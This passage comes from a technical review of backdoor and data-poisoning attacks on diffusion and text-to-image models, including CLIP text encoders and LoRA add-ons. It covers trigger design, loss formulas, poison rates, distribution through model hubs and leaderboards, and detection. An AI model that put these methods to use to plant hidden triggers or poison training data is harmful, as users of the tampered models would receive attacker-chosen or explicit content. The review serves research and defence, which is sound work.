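so the correct answer is no longer just the noise. It also includes a share of $r$, and the fraction in front of $r$ works out at almost exactly half of $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. For the same pixel as before, with $r = 1$, the noisy value is $-0.5 + 0.5 + 0.433 = 0.433$, and the denoiser should answer about 0.93 where a normal example would require 0.5.

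At each step, the ordinary DDPM sampler subtracts a small part of the denoiser's prediction. If the prediction contains some of the trigger, each step also removes a little of the trigger, and by the end only the attacker's picture is left. The attacker does not need to change the sampling code. Anyone who runs DDPM from noise containing the trigger gets the hidden picture.

The drawback of this approach is that the correction fits only one sampler. Chou and colleagues altered 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data, with a stop sign as both trigger and target. With DDPM, the error between the output and the target was 0.009. With DDIM, the attack barely worked. The error was 0.128, not much better than the 0.148 of a clean model that had not been trained on the target. They call the attack "less effective" with faster samplers, which understates this result.

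Chou and colleagues say the backdoor fails with DDIM because DDIM drops DDPM's assumption that each step depends only on the one before. The formulas suggest a more concrete reason, which is that DDIM adds no fresh noise, so it needs to remove only about half as much of the predicted noise per step as DDPM does. It therefore removes only about half of the trigger. The correction for this pixel would have to be about 0.87 instead of 0.43 to work with DDIM.

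### How much altered data and training it takes

Chou and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that a 5% poison rate is enough in most CIFAR-10 settings. The table shows the results after 50 epochs (passes through the training data) of fine-tuning, with a gray square as the trigger and a picture of a hat as the target.

| Poison rate | Error between output and target | FID without the trigger |
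|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean model as downloaded) | 0.241 | 14.83 |
| 5% | 0.158 | 8.53 |
| 10% | 0.007 | 8.81 |
| 20% | 0.00001 | 8.89 |
| 50% | 0.00001 | 10.25 |
| 90% | 0.00001 | 19.09 |

The attack works some of the time at a 5% poisoning rate and reliably at 10% to 20%. The backdoored models had better FID than the clean downloaded model at every rate up to 50%. Fine-tuning had improved that particular model, so a user who compared the two by FID would choose the backdoored one.

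A poison rate of 5% is enough if the attacker trains the model from scratch. Chou and colleagues did this for 400 epochs and got an error of 0.000003, but the model's normal images were much worse, with an FID of 18.01 against 8.53 for the fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning took an eighth as many epochs and gave better images, and its backdoor was also nearly perfect at a poison rate of 20% or more. Fine-tuning is clearly the better choice for an attacker who can alter as much data as they like.

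On CelebA-HQ, a set of face images at 256 by 256 pixels, Chou and colleagues used a pair of glasses as the trigger and a cat as the target. Altering 20% of the data reduced the error from 0.385 to 0.003, and the FID improved slightly, from 8.43 to 7.43. But with a gray square as the trigger and a hat as the target, altering 20% still left an error of 0.066, and it took 30% to reduce it to 0.001. The required rate therefore depends on the trigger and the target as well as on the image size.

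### Other samplers and other kinds of model

The same three researchers fixed the sampler problem in VillanDiffusion, published in 2023. Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, write the common form of these attacks as

$$\hat x_t = a(t)\,\hat x_0 + b(t)\,\epsilon + c(t)\,\delta,$$

where $\hat x_0$ is the attacker's picture and $c(t)$ sets how much of the trigger is present at each timestep. BadDiffusion and TrojDiff then amount to different choices for the three schedules. VillanDiffusion adds a setting $\zeta$ for how much randomness the sampler uses, so that the attacker can adjust the correction to suit DDPM, DDIM or something else. It also extends the attack to latent diffusion models, the type behind Stable Diffusion, and to an older family known as score-based models.

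VillanDiffusion works better on some types of diffusion model than others. When Truong and Le tested it at a poison rate of 10%, it succeeded 96% of the time on a CIFAR-10 pixel model and 76% of the time on a latent model trained on faces. On score-based models it needed a much higher poison rate, with no success at 45% and a 70% success rate at 50%.

Flow models are a newer relative of diffusion models, and Stable Diffusion 3 uses a version of the technique. A rectified flow, the variant that Qi and Xu (2024), in *TrojFlow*, attacked, connects each noise sample to an image by a straight line and trains a network to predict the direction of travel:

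$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_T, \qquad \text{prediction target: } x_T - x_0.$$

This formula does not require $x_T$ to be Gaussian, so the attacker can replace it with triggered noise without changing the loss or the sampler. For the earlier pixel, the triggered noise is $0.4 + 0.6\times 0.5 = 0.7$ and the target is −1, so the network should predict the difference, 1.7. Subtracting 1.7 from the starting value of 0.7 gives −1. The trigger disappears because it was part of the starting point, and the attacker doesn't need the corrections that a diffusion model requires.

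Qi and Xu used TrojDiff's setup on CIFAR-10, with horses as the target. Their attack succeeded 94.1% of the time with the Hello Kitty trigger and 91.6% with the white square, while FID rose from 4.19 to 4.66 and 4.54, respectively. After 20,000 training steps, their attack already had a 75.6% success rate, while TrojDiff's was still zero.

The final success rates of the two attacks are not directly comparable, because Qi and Xu's classifier recognized 99.1% of real horses and the one in the TrojDiff study recognized only 90%. But that difference cannot explain the gap at 20,000 steps, which Qi and Xu attribute in part to rectified flow being easier to train in general.

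They also tried a trigger with no pattern. They drew ten samples of ordinary Gaussian noise and trained the model to turn each into a different cartoon picture, Mickey Mouse or one of nine Pokémon. Because the samples are ordinary random noise, no statistical test on the noise could single them out. The attacker has to supply one of these exact samples to set off the backdoor.

All of these measurements come from a small model without text prompts. Qi and Xu showed example pictures for CelebA but took no measurements, so it is not yet known how well the attack would work on a system the size of Stable Diffusion 3.

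### Faint triggers and tiny poison rates

Triggers such as Hello Kitty and stop signs are easy to spot, both for a person looking at the poisoned data and for a program trying to reconstruct the trigger from the model. In *UIBDiffusion*, Han, Zhao and colleagues replaced them with a universal adversarial perturbation, a single faint pattern that makes an image classifier fail on most pictures. They trained a small generator to produce the pattern, using an ordinary classifier to evaluate it, and then planted it in diffusion models with VillanDiffusion's method. One pattern works for any image, and they tested the attack on pixel, latent and score-based models with eleven samplers.

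They hypothesize that such a pattern shifts the noise about as much as a visible trigger does, but has no clear shape for a defender to reconstruct.

TooBad also uses a faint trigger, but Truong and Le designed theirs to suit the diffusion model itself. They noticed that some triggers take hold much faster than others, even with identical training. Before planting anything, they therefore freeze the clean model and search for a trigger that already pushes its output toward the attacker's picture. The search minimizes

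$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\lVert a(t)\,\hat x_0 + b(t)\,\epsilon - M_\theta(\epsilon+\delta,\,t)\rVert^2,$$

where $M_\theta(\epsilon+\delta, t)$ is the partly denoised image that the clean model reaches at timestep $t$ when it starts from triggered noise. The fine-tuning then has less left to do.

To keep the trigger faint, no value in the noise may change by more than 0.15, and only a fifth of the values may change at all. For a CIFAR-10 image, this limits the trigger to a length of 3.7, compared with a typical length of 55 for the noise. The search takes about five minutes, compared with two hours for 50 epochs of fine-tuning.

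Truong and Le measured how often three attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10 with a hat as the target:

| Poison rate | Altered images out of 50,000 | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 100 | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 500 | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 38% | 16% | 98% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 96% | 74% | 99% |

The advantage at low rates is too large to be explained by the settings. The results in the middle columns are less certain, because Han and colleagues report that UIBDiffusion beats VillanDiffusion at 5%, while Truong and Le found the reverse, and each group was comparing its own attack with a rival's.

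It is less clear why an attacker would need such a low poison rate. Truong and Le argue that attackers can usually alter only a small part of the training data. But in their own scenario the attacker does the fine-tuning, so that limit does not apply.

An attacker who can only add images to another developer's dataset cannot carry out this attack. Each altered example requires changes to the forward process and the denoiser's training target, which only the person running the training code can make. The benefits of TooBad are shorter fine-tuning, less damage to normal images and a trigger that is harder to reconstruct.

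BadRSSD moves the attack to the representation layer, the part of the network that encodes what an image contains, so checking only finished pictures or noise predictions may miss part of the problem.

### Can an attacker reach the starting noise?

All of these attacks require someone to put the trigger into the input. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of them therefore have "little practical value", however well the trigger is hidden. When a victim downloads a model and generates images, the victim's own computer draws the starting noise, and the attacker has no access to it.

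The attacker also can't rely on ordinary noise activating the backdoor by chance, at least with a visible trigger. Suppose the trigger adds 1 to every value in a 14 by 14 square, which has 588 values across three color channels. The average of 588 standard normal draws has a standard deviation of about 0.041, so the average of ordinary noise in the square would have to land about 24 standard deviations from zero to match the trigger.

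I find no good answer to this objection for plain image generation.

 An attacker who controls both the model and the noise could simply save the hidden picture and skip the backdoor.

The objection is weaker when the model takes in an image from outside. In inpainting, a diffusion model fills in the damaged or missing parts of a picture that somebody supplies, and that picture can contain the trigger. Chou and colleagues tested this with a BadDiffusion model whose trigger was a stop sign. They damaged 2,048 pictures by adding noise or cutting out lines or boxes, and asked the model to repair them. It repaired the pictures without a stop sign normally, but when a picture contained one, it produced the attacker's picture instead. A public photo-repair website would be exposed to this attack because any visitor can upload a picture.

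Purification has the same weakness, since a purifier processes whatever image a stranger submits, and researchers have since adapted TrojDiff to attack purifiers.

GoodDiffusion uses the backdoor mechanism to protect model ownership. In general, an owner can use a secret trigger as a signature. If a suspect model turns the triggered noise into the owner's chosen picture, it is very likely a copy. This works best when the suspected thief has published the weights, because the owner can then choose the starting noise. If the copy runs behind a website that draws its own noise, the owner, like an attacker, cannot supply the trigger.

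Aiken and colleagues propose an attack that needs no triggered noise. The victim downloads a model to generate extra training images for a classifier, such as one that recognizes road signs. The model generates images to match class labels, but occasionally generates a tampered one. Training on these images backdoors the classifier, though the attacker never accessed the victim's computer.

To build such a model, Aiken and colleagues add the trigger to the altered examples only during a window of timesteps, for instance from 750 down to 250. At noisier timesteps the model trains on normal targets, so generation starts as it would in a clean model. During training, the trigger appears with images of every class, but only the images of one chosen class are tampered with.

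The trigger still exists during training, but ordinary noise can now set off the backdoor at a rate that depends on the trigger's size. On a set of German road signs, ordinary noise produced tampered pictures about 15% of the time with a 4 by 4 trigger, but only about 1% of the time with an 8 by 8 trigger, probably because random noise resembles a small pattern more often than a large one. Triggers in the last 500 steps mostly failed, presumably because the main content of the image has already settled by then.

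Aiken and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, the German signs, and CALISA, their own collection of 40 kinds of Canadian and American road signs. The tampering was a magenta square of 8 by 8 pixels. With ordinary noise and DDPM sampling, the square appeared in 2.7% to 28.5% of the images of the chosen class, depending on the setup, and almost never in other classes.

They then trained classifiers on the generated pictures. In the most successful version, when the generator was asked for the chosen class, it sometimes produced a picture of any other class with the square on it, which was labelled as the chosen class. The classifier learned to associate the square with that label, so putting the square on any sign made it give the chosen label 98.5% of the time for the German signs and 86.9% of the time for CALISA. Its accuracy on untouched signs fell by less than two percentage points.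 An attacker can deliver this trigger in practice by putting a sticker on a road sign.

Aiken and colleagues also tried to make a version of the attack that affects only one kind of sign, but the resulting classifiers misread other signs with the square too. The researchers concede that this version does not work yet. They describe the attack's effect on image quality as negligible, which is true for DDPM but doubtful for DDIM, where the FID on CIFAR-10 rose by 1.8 to 3.2.

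The magenta square is also so easy to see that anyone who looked through a few dozen generated stop signs would probably notice it. Aiken and colleagues chose it so that a program could count the tampered pictures automatically. They expect subtler marks to work in a real attack but did not test any.

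## Backdoors triggered by words and carried by add-on modules

Few attackers can supply the starting noise, but anyone can type a prompt into a text-to-image system. The trigger can be a phrase people use anyway, or an odd character they paste in without noticing. The attacker can hide the backdoor in the text encoder, the denoiser or an add-on such as a LoRA.

### A look-alike letter in the text encoder

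Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) tampered with only this encoder.

The attack's usual trigger is a letter that looks like another letter. The Latin "o" and the Cyrillic "o" look the same on a screen but have different character codes, so the text encoder can learn to react to only one of them. In one example, a prompt about boats on a lake that contains a Cyrillic "o" produces an image of the singer Rick Astley, a reference to rickrolling, the internet prank that gave the attack its name.

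The training uses two copies of the encoder. The teacher $E$ never changes. The student $\tilde E$ starts out identical and learns to minimize

$$L = d\big(E(w),\,\tilde E(w)\big) + 0.1\; d\big(E(y),\,\tilde E(v\oplus t)\big),$$

averaged over many prompts. Here $w$ is a normal prompt, $v \oplus t$ is a prompt with the trigger in it, and $y$ is the prompt whose picture the attacker wants. The distance $d$ is small when two encodings point in the same direction. The first term keeps normal prompts as they were, and the second makes the student encode a triggered prompt the way the teacher encodes $y$. The denoiser then receives a perfectly ordinary request for Rick Astley.

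In one version, the attacker's prompt replaces everything the user typed. In another, the trigger changes the meaning of a single word, so the attacker can turn a picture into a black-and-white photo without changing its subject.

The attack needs the public encoder and any collection of English sentences, but no images. Planting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on one graphics card.

Struppek and colleagues don't report an attack success rate because they think a yes-or-no measure suits this kind of attack poorly. They instead measured how closely the pictures matched the attacker's prompt. The pictures still matched well with 32 backdoors in one encoder, each with its own trigger character, and the FID for normal prompts did not get worse. When they used this encoder in an image search engine, changing one character in the query made the engine return pictures of the attacker's choice,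 so the backdoor affects any system that uses the encoder.

Swapping a single letter sometimes left traces of the original prompt in the picture, and changes of appearance did not always work on celebrities. The encoder can also only steer the denoiser toward content it can already generate. An attacker must also get the Cyrillic letter into the prompt, which Struppek and colleagues suggest could be done with a malicious tool that offers to improve prompts, or with doctored prompts posted online for others to copy. A filter for non-Latin characters would stop this trigger, but emoji and ordinary words also work as triggers.

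### Retraining the denoiser

An attacker who wants Stable Diffusion to put one exact picture in the top left corner of every image has to change the denoiser, because no prompt can do this. Zhai, Dong and colleagues (2023) changed the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with an attack named BadT2I, described in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*. Their default trigger is a zero-width space, a character that is invisible on screen but still reaches the text encoder.

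Like the attack on the encoder, BadT2I uses a frozen clean copy of the model as a teacher. Suppose the attacker wants cats instead of dogs. Take a picture of a cat with the caption "a cat on a sofa", and change the caption to "a dog on a sofa" with the trigger in front. The denoiser learns to minimize

$$\lVert\, \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_{\text{trigger + dog}}) - \hat\epsilon(z_t, t, c_{\text{cat}}) \,\rVert^2,$$

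where $z_t$ is the noisy cat picture and $\hat\epsilon$ is the frozen copy's prediction for the original caption. The other half of the loss uses ordinary dog pictures without the trigger, and there the denoiser has to agree with the frozen copy. Despite the title, then, the attacker needs control of the training loss as well as the data.

For the corner patch, Zhai and colleagues trained on images that already had the patch. For a change of style, they took the teacher model's output for the same prompt with a phrase such as "oil painting" added. The clean model's FID was 12.97.

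| Target | Training steps | Success rate | FID without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in the corner (3 pictures) | 2,000 | 88.5% to 98.8% | 13.00 to 13.44 |
| Swapped object (dog to cat, motorbike to bicycle) | 8,000 | 65.8% to 73.0% | 12.75 to 12.95 |
| Added style (3 styles) | 8,000 | 60.1% to 75.7% | 13.16 to 13.25 |

The 2,000 steps took under two hours on four high-end graphics cards, and swapping an object needed only 500 captioned pictures. This costs far more than the attack on the text encoder, but a hobbyist could still afford to rent the hardware.

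The backdoor generalized to words with related meanings. The model trained to swap dogs for cats drew a kitten when the prompt contained the trigger and "puppy", a word absent from the backdoor training. Such generalization can also reveal the attack. When Zhai and colleagues used the phrase "I love diffusion" as the trigger, the patch also appeared for prompts that contained only some of those words. They fixed this by adding fragments of the phrase to the normal training examples.

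Many users fine-tune a downloaded model on their own pictures, and Zhai and colleagues found that the backdoor survived this. After 10,000 further steps of ordinary training, the mean squared error between the patch region and the attacker's picture was still only 0.068. The backdoor disappeared quickly when they put the trigger at the start of some captions during the new training, but a user would have to know the trigger to do this.

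### Personalization and direct editing

Users often want to teach a model a new subject, such as their own dog, from a handful of photographs. Textual inversion does this by learning a vector for one new word without changing the model's weights. DreamBooth fine-tunes the denoiser so that a rare word stands for the subject. An attacker can use either method to plant a backdoor by training on mismatched examples, such as cat pictures for the phrase "beautiful car", which then triggers the backdoor when a user types it. According to *Backdoor Sentinel*, a small number of pictures is enough.

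*When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu et al., 2026) reran an attack of this kind on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and it succeeded 82.5% of the time. Of the attacks tested, it also did the most damage to normal pictures, with an FID of 28.46 measured against the clean model, compared with 16.56 for BadT2I.

EvilEdit, published in 2024, needs no pictures and no training. It rewrites the cross-attention matrices that turn a word's vector $c$ into its key and its value, so that the trigger produces the key and value of the attacker's target. The usual way to calculate such an edit is to look for a new matrix $W'$ that minimizes

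$$\lVert W'c_{\text{trigger}} - Wc_{\text{target}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W' - W\rVert^2,$$

where the second term keeps $W'$ close to the original $W$. This problem has an exact solution:

$$W' = W + \frac{W(c_{\text{target}} - c_{\text{trigger}})\,c_{\text{trigger}}^{\top}}{\lambda + \lVert c_{\text{trigger}}\rVert^2}.$$

A computer can calculate this almost instantly, and the original paper has "in one second" in its title. The edit can also affect words other than the trigger. If the trigger's vector has length 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the formula moves the trigger 91% of the way to the target. A word whose vector is at right angles to the trigger's does not change, but a word whose vector has a dot product of 0.5 with the trigger's shifts half as much as the trigger does. With the trigger "beautiful cat", plain "cat" may therefore change too.

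In tests by Lyu and colleagues, EvilEdit succeeded 98.3% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and changed about 19 million of the denoiser's 860 million weights. Among the attacks on the denoiser, it clearly has the best balance between success rate and number of weights changed. The victim still has to download a complete model from the attacker, a requirement the attacker can avoid by putting the backdoor in a LoRA file.

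### LoRA files that pose as harmless styles

A LoRA file works on top of a base model that the user already trusts. Lyu and colleagues first tried the obvious attack, training a LoRA on normal car pictures and cat pictures captioned "cool car". It failed, with a success rate of 5.4% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% on the larger SDXL.

The proposed explanation is that "car" and "cool car" have nearly the same vector, but the training data pair them with completely different pictures. A LoRA has few adjustable parameters, so learning one pairing interferes with learning the other, and neither the trigger nor the training becomes stable.

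Their attack, MasqLoRA, moves the trigger out of the way. It trains a correction to the text encoder as well as one to the denoiser, and adds this term to the loss for the altered examples:

$$(1 - s_{\text{cat}})^2 + (1 + s_{\text{car}})^2.$$

Here $s_{\text{cat}}$ is the cosine similarity between the new encoding of the trigger and the original encoding of "cat", and $s_{\text{car}}$ is the same for "car". The term pulls "cool car" toward "cat" and pushes it away from "car", so the denoiser no longer has to produce different outputs from nearly identical encodings. Without this term, the success rate was low. When it was weighted too heavily, "car" alone also began to produce cats.

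MasqLoRA also multiplies the denoising loss of each altered example by $1 + 5t/T$, so the noisiest timestep counts about six times as much as the cleanest. The reverse process sets a picture's overall shape while the noise is still heavy, and this shape has to differ between a cat and a car.

Lyu and colleagues averaged their main results over three targets (cat, dog and plane), with 5,000 triggered pictures for each. They used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether each picture showed the target. The CLIP score in the last column measures how well normal pictures match their prompts, and higher is better. All these results are for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

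| Attack | Weights changed or added | Success rate | CLIP score, normal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | – | – | 33.12 |
| None (harmless LoRA) | 11 million | – | 32.36 |
| BadT2I | 860 million | 75.2% | 28.45 |
| Personalization | 860 million | 82.5% | 27.43 |
| EvilEdit | 19 million | 98.3% | 28.31 |
| LoRA with altered data only | 15 million | 5.4% | 32.26 |
| MasqLoRA | 28 million | 99.8% | 31.42 |

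Lyu and colleagues reran the rival attacks themselves, so those rows deserve some caution. However, their figure for BadT2I is slightly better than the 65.8% and 73.0% that Zhai and colleagues reported for swapped objects, so they do not seem to have put it at a disadvantage. MasqLoRA also reached 99.6% on SDXL.

The backdoored file has about two and a half times as many weights as the harmless one. This probably wouldn't raise suspicion, since the size of a LoRA depends on the rank its maker chose. The attack also takes only 25 passes through a small set of pictures, 30% of them altered.

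In a more worrying test, Lyu and colleagues hid backdoors in LoRAs for six artistic styles, such as pixel art and cyberpunk. Nudity, violence, gore or similar material appeared in 75% to 88% of triggered pictures. The trigger was the phrase "high-quality", which many people habitually put in their prompts, so victims would set off the backdoor without any help from the attacker. They would also soon notice that something was wrong with the file. An attacker who wants to stay hidden for long needs a rarer trigger and a way to get people to type it.

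People often load several LoRAs at once. When Lyu and colleagues stacked four backdoored LoRAs for objects, the attack's success rate fell only from 99.8% to 91.6%. With four style LoRAs it fell from 81.4% to 65.5%, and the quality of normal pictures also dropped. They stacked only their own backdoored files, so they did not test one backdoored LoRA combined with several harmless ones, which must be the more common situation.

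Words similar to a LoRA's trigger can also activate its backdoor, as in BadT2I. In *TokenScanner*, Liu and Zhang (2026) trained hundreds of backdoored LoRAs with seven versions of four published attacks. They found that most fragments of a trigger, and most words close to it in the text encoder, could also set off the backdoor. For example, if the trigger is "fashion", then "fashionable" may also produce a strong response. This makes accidental activation more likely than if only the exact trigger worked.

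### Triggers hidden inside a picture

Stable Diffusion can also start from a picture supplied by the user. It adds noise to the picture, in an amount controlled by a strength setting between 0 and 1, and then denoises it according to a prompt. *Parasite* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses this process to hide a trigger in the picture itself.

They used steganography, which conceals one message inside another. The attacker converts the picture into frequencies, much as JPEG compression does, adds a faint copy of the hidden image to some of them, and converts the result back. The picture looks unchanged to a casual viewer.

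The training target is simple. Let $x'_t$ be the noisy version of the doctored picture and $y$ the hidden image. The denoiser should answer

$$\epsilon_y = \frac{x'_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

Putting this output into the formula for estimating the clean image gives exactly $y$. For example, the pixel in the first table of this report has a brightness of 0.6 and a noisy value of −0.256 at timestep 250. If the hidden image is black at that point ($y = -1$), the denoiser should now output about 0.68 instead of the true noise, −1, and the sampler will move toward black.

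This attack is unusual because the trigger contains the target. The model learns to extract whatever drawing is hidden in the picture, so the attacker can choose a new target image after the model is in use. Chen, Pan and colleagues tested this with Chinese characters. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the success rate was 98.1% for characters in the training set and 97.6% for new ones. On Realistic Vision 4.0, a popular variant, the rates were 99.5% and 98.1%. Altering 5% of the training pictures and making one pass through the data were enough.

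The hiding strength the attacker chooses affects both how visible the hidden image is and whether the attack works. At a strength of 0.25 a viewer could easily see the shape, at 0.05 the attack worked and the shape was hard to spot, and at 0.01 the model failed to find the pattern and its normal pictures were much worse. The user's choice of editing strength can also defeat the attack. At 0.2 the hidden image came out clearly, at 0.4 to 0.6 it began to blend into the background, and above 0.8 it was gone, presumably because the added noise had buried it. Two detectors, Elijah and TERD, caught none of the backdoored models, but they had been built to find triggers in the starting noise.

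The attacker could upload a doctored picture to a public editing website, as with BadDiffusion, or post it where other people will find and edit it.

### When a word and a picture compete

Some editing models take both a photograph and a written instruction, so an attacker can plant a trigger in each. *When One Modality Rules Them All* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that when both triggers are used, the word accounts for nearly all of the attack's effect.

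One study used a LoRA to fine-tune InstructPix2Pix, an editing model built on Stable Diffusion, on celebrity faces. Each trigger paired an object in the photograph with words in the text: a white box with "mignneko", eyeglasses with "anonymous", and a stop sign with "latte coffee". The attacker's target was always a picture of a cat. In one set of runs, a third of the altered examples contained only the image trigger, a third only the text trigger, and a third both.

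To compare the triggers, Wang and colleagues give every output a score $v$, which is its similarity to the attacker's picture minus its similarity to the normal output. They then divide the credit with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. For the image trigger it is

$$\phi_{\text{image}} = \tfrac12\big[v(\text{image}) - v(\text{none})\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{word})\big].$$

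This is the average of the image trigger's effect on its own and its effect when the word is also present. They also report an interaction term, $v(\text{both}) - v(\text{image}) - v(\text{word}) + v(\text{none})$. The separate effect of each trigger follows algebraically from the published averages. The table shows how far each trigger moved the score when each kind of altered example made up 5% of the data. The last column comes from a separate test in which they trained with the image trigger alone.

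| Triggers | Image trigger only | Word only | Both | Success when trained without the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White box and "mignneko" | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 77.6% |
| Eyeglasses and "anonymous" | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 60.9% |
| Stop sign and "latte coffee" | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 69.8% |

The image triggers can work on their own, as the last column shows. But when the model was also trained on a word trigger, they had little effect, even though a third of the altered examples contained only the image trigger. This held in all 18 combinations of triggers, poison rates and training methods. The share of the effect credited to the word ranged from 0.74 to 1.00, and the share credited to the image from 0.004 to 0.14.

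Wang and colleagues describe combining the triggers as slightly counterproductive because the interaction term is always negative. I read this more mildly, since the word alone already brings the output to the target and the image trigger has nothing left to add. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns the word first because it gives a stronger and more consistent training signal, but they did not test this explanation.

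All the results come from one editing model, one face dataset and one target, so other systems may behave differently. Still, a high success rate with both triggers present is weak evidence that both work, and someone attacking such a service might only need to type a word.

### How these models reach users

A backdoor does no harm until somebody runs the model, so attackers need a way to distribute it. Struppek and colleagues consider attackers who publish a tampered encoder under a web address or account name that closely resembles the real one. Zhai and colleagues also consider companies that plant backdoors in models they train for paying customers. The easiest route is probably to upload an appealing model or LoRA to Hugging Face or Civitai, where a single popular LoRA can collect hundreds of thousands of downloads, according to Lyu and colleagues. Users also merge downloaded models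 into new ones, which can pass a backdoor on.

In *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*, Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) counted 76,372 text-to-image models on Hugging Face in May 2025. Of these, 47,327 (62%) were modified versions of other models, but they received less than 14% of the month's 27.5 million downloads. Add-on modules such as LoRAs accounted for only 3.3% of downloads, or about 900,000, not counting downloads from Civitai. Liu and Zhang report that Hugging Face examined 10,000 image-generation models in June 2026 and found that more than 70% were LoRA-based.

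Suri and colleagues argue that an attacker could use leaderboards, the public rankings that many people consult before choosing a model, to make an upload stand out among all these files. To test this, they fine-tuned SDXL on 200 normal pictures and 300 pictures of boys in Nike T-shirts, with captions that mentioned the boy but not the shirt. Afterwards, 96.9% of pictures for prompts with the word "boy" contained a Nike logo, compared with 0.9% before. These pictures still match their prompts, so an automatic test of prompt-matching should not lower their scores because of the logo.

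They found no public leaderboard that ranked image models by automatic tests, so they built one. Their backdoored model rose from sixth place to fourth on prompt-matching and dropped slightly on image quality. Other leaderboards rely on visitors, who see pictures from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. There, the backdoor helps the attacker cheat by asking for a picture of a boy and voting for the one with a Nike logo. In a simulation, this method identified the backdoored model every time.

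Suri and colleagues deliberately did not submit any models to a real leaderboard. Their study shows that a backdoored model can keep its ranking and that its maker could recognize the model in an anonymous vote. It does not show how many votes an attacker would need, or whether the site would notice them. Their best evidence that people trust copies of models uploaded by strangers comes from language models. In May 2025, a compressed version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, uploaded by one individual, had 304,000 downloads, while the original had 316,000.

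### Harmful code and trained-in backdoors

News reports about malicious models on Hugging Face mostly concern a different danger, harmful code in the model file. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about a hundred such models, and a year later another company, ReversingLabs, reported two more. Many models used pickle, a Python file format that can carry instructions which run as soon as somebody opens the file. Some of the files gave the attacker remote control of the victim's computer. JFrog also called this a backdoor, but it gave access to the computer regardless of what the model had learned.

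Harmful code and trained-in backdoors need different remedies. A file format that stores only numbers, such as safetensors, keeps out the code but not the backdoor, because the backdoor consists entirely of numbers.

There is very little evidence of trained-in backdoors in the image models people use. The researchers cited in this section made all their backdoored models themselves, and none of them reports finding one that a stranger had planted. Such backdoors may still exist, but it can be hard to say what counts as one. Many honest LoRAs respond to a special word that their makers advertise, and the main difference from a backdoor is that the user knows about it.

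Liu and Zhang came closest to searching public LoRAs for backdoors. They ran their detector on 840 popular LoRAs from public sharing sites, and it flagged about 92. They had assumed that all 840 were harmless, so they counted all the flagged ones as false alarms. They were probably right about most of them, because they had set the detector to flag roughly one harmless LoRA in ten. But they would also have counted any backdoored LoRA it flagged as a false alarm.

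## Poisoned training data when the attacker does not control training

Most backdoored models and LoRA files come from attackers who run the training themselves. An attacker who only contributes data has to get altered images past the developer's filters, and those images must then have the intended effect under ordinary training.

Web-scale collections such as LAION-5B are lists of links, so an attacker can buy an expired web address on the list and put a new picture there, as Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) suggest in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*. An attacker can also upload an attractive dataset to Hugging Face and wait for people to fine-tune on it. Many newer models also learn from people's ratings of pictures, which gives the raters some influence over training.

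### Mislabeled pictures

In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) applied BadNets, a 2017 attack on classifiers, to diffusion models without changing the loss or the sampler. BadNets pastes a small pattern onto some training pictures and gives them a wrong label. For the target prompt "A photo of a garbage truck", they pasted the pattern onto pictures of other things and relabeled them as garbage trucks, leaving the pictures of real garbage trucks unmodified.

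Researchers altered 10% of ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, trained Stable Diffusion on it and generated 1,000 images from a prompt for a garbage truck. Of these, 54% showed the wrong object with the attacker's pattern on it, 19.4% showed a garbage truck with the pattern, and 26.1% showed a normal garbage truck.

The 54% is unsurprising because the ten classes are of similar size. The altered tenth of the data was about as large as the garbage truck class, so roughly half the pictures with that caption showed something else. The 19.4% is more surprising, because no garbage truck in the training data carried the pattern. The model had learned to associate the pattern with the caption and added it to correctly drawn trucks. Pan and colleagues call the overall increase "trigger amplification". When they altered only 1% of the data, most of the extra patterns appeared on correctly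 drawn objects.

Images for other prompts were as good as a clean model's, with an FID of 22.88 against 22.91. The model itself generates the trigger pattern, so anyone who asks for a garbage truck is affected without having to supply a trigger. A developer who generates a few hundred images per class could notice the repeated pattern, and this chance of detection is the "castle wall" in the paper's title.

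Mislabeled pictures are also easy to filter. When *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar attack, a program that scores how well each caption fits its picture caught 89% of the mislabeled pictures but also discarded 10% of the clean data. The Nightshade attack itself is designed to get past such a filter.

### Nightshade

Shan and colleagues observe that a typical concept appears in only a small share of the training data, which they call concept sparsity. LAION-Aesthetic, a popular subset of LAION-5B, has about 600 million captioned images, but the word "dog" appears in only about 0.1% of the captions and "fantasy" in 0.04%. An attacker who wants to corrupt what a model learns about one word therefore competes mainly with the images for that word and related ones.

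Suppose the attacker wants the model to draw cats when asked for dogs. Nightshade makes the poisoned examples in three steps:

1. Collect real dog pictures with captions that are clearly about dogs, using a text encoder to find the best matches.
2. Ask a public image generator for "a photo of a cat" many times.
3. Give each dog picture one of these cats as a partner, and change the dog picture slightly until the generator's image encoder produces nearly the same output for both.

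With $x$ for the dog picture, $x^a$ for the cat, $F$ for the encoder and $\delta$ for the change, the last step minimizes

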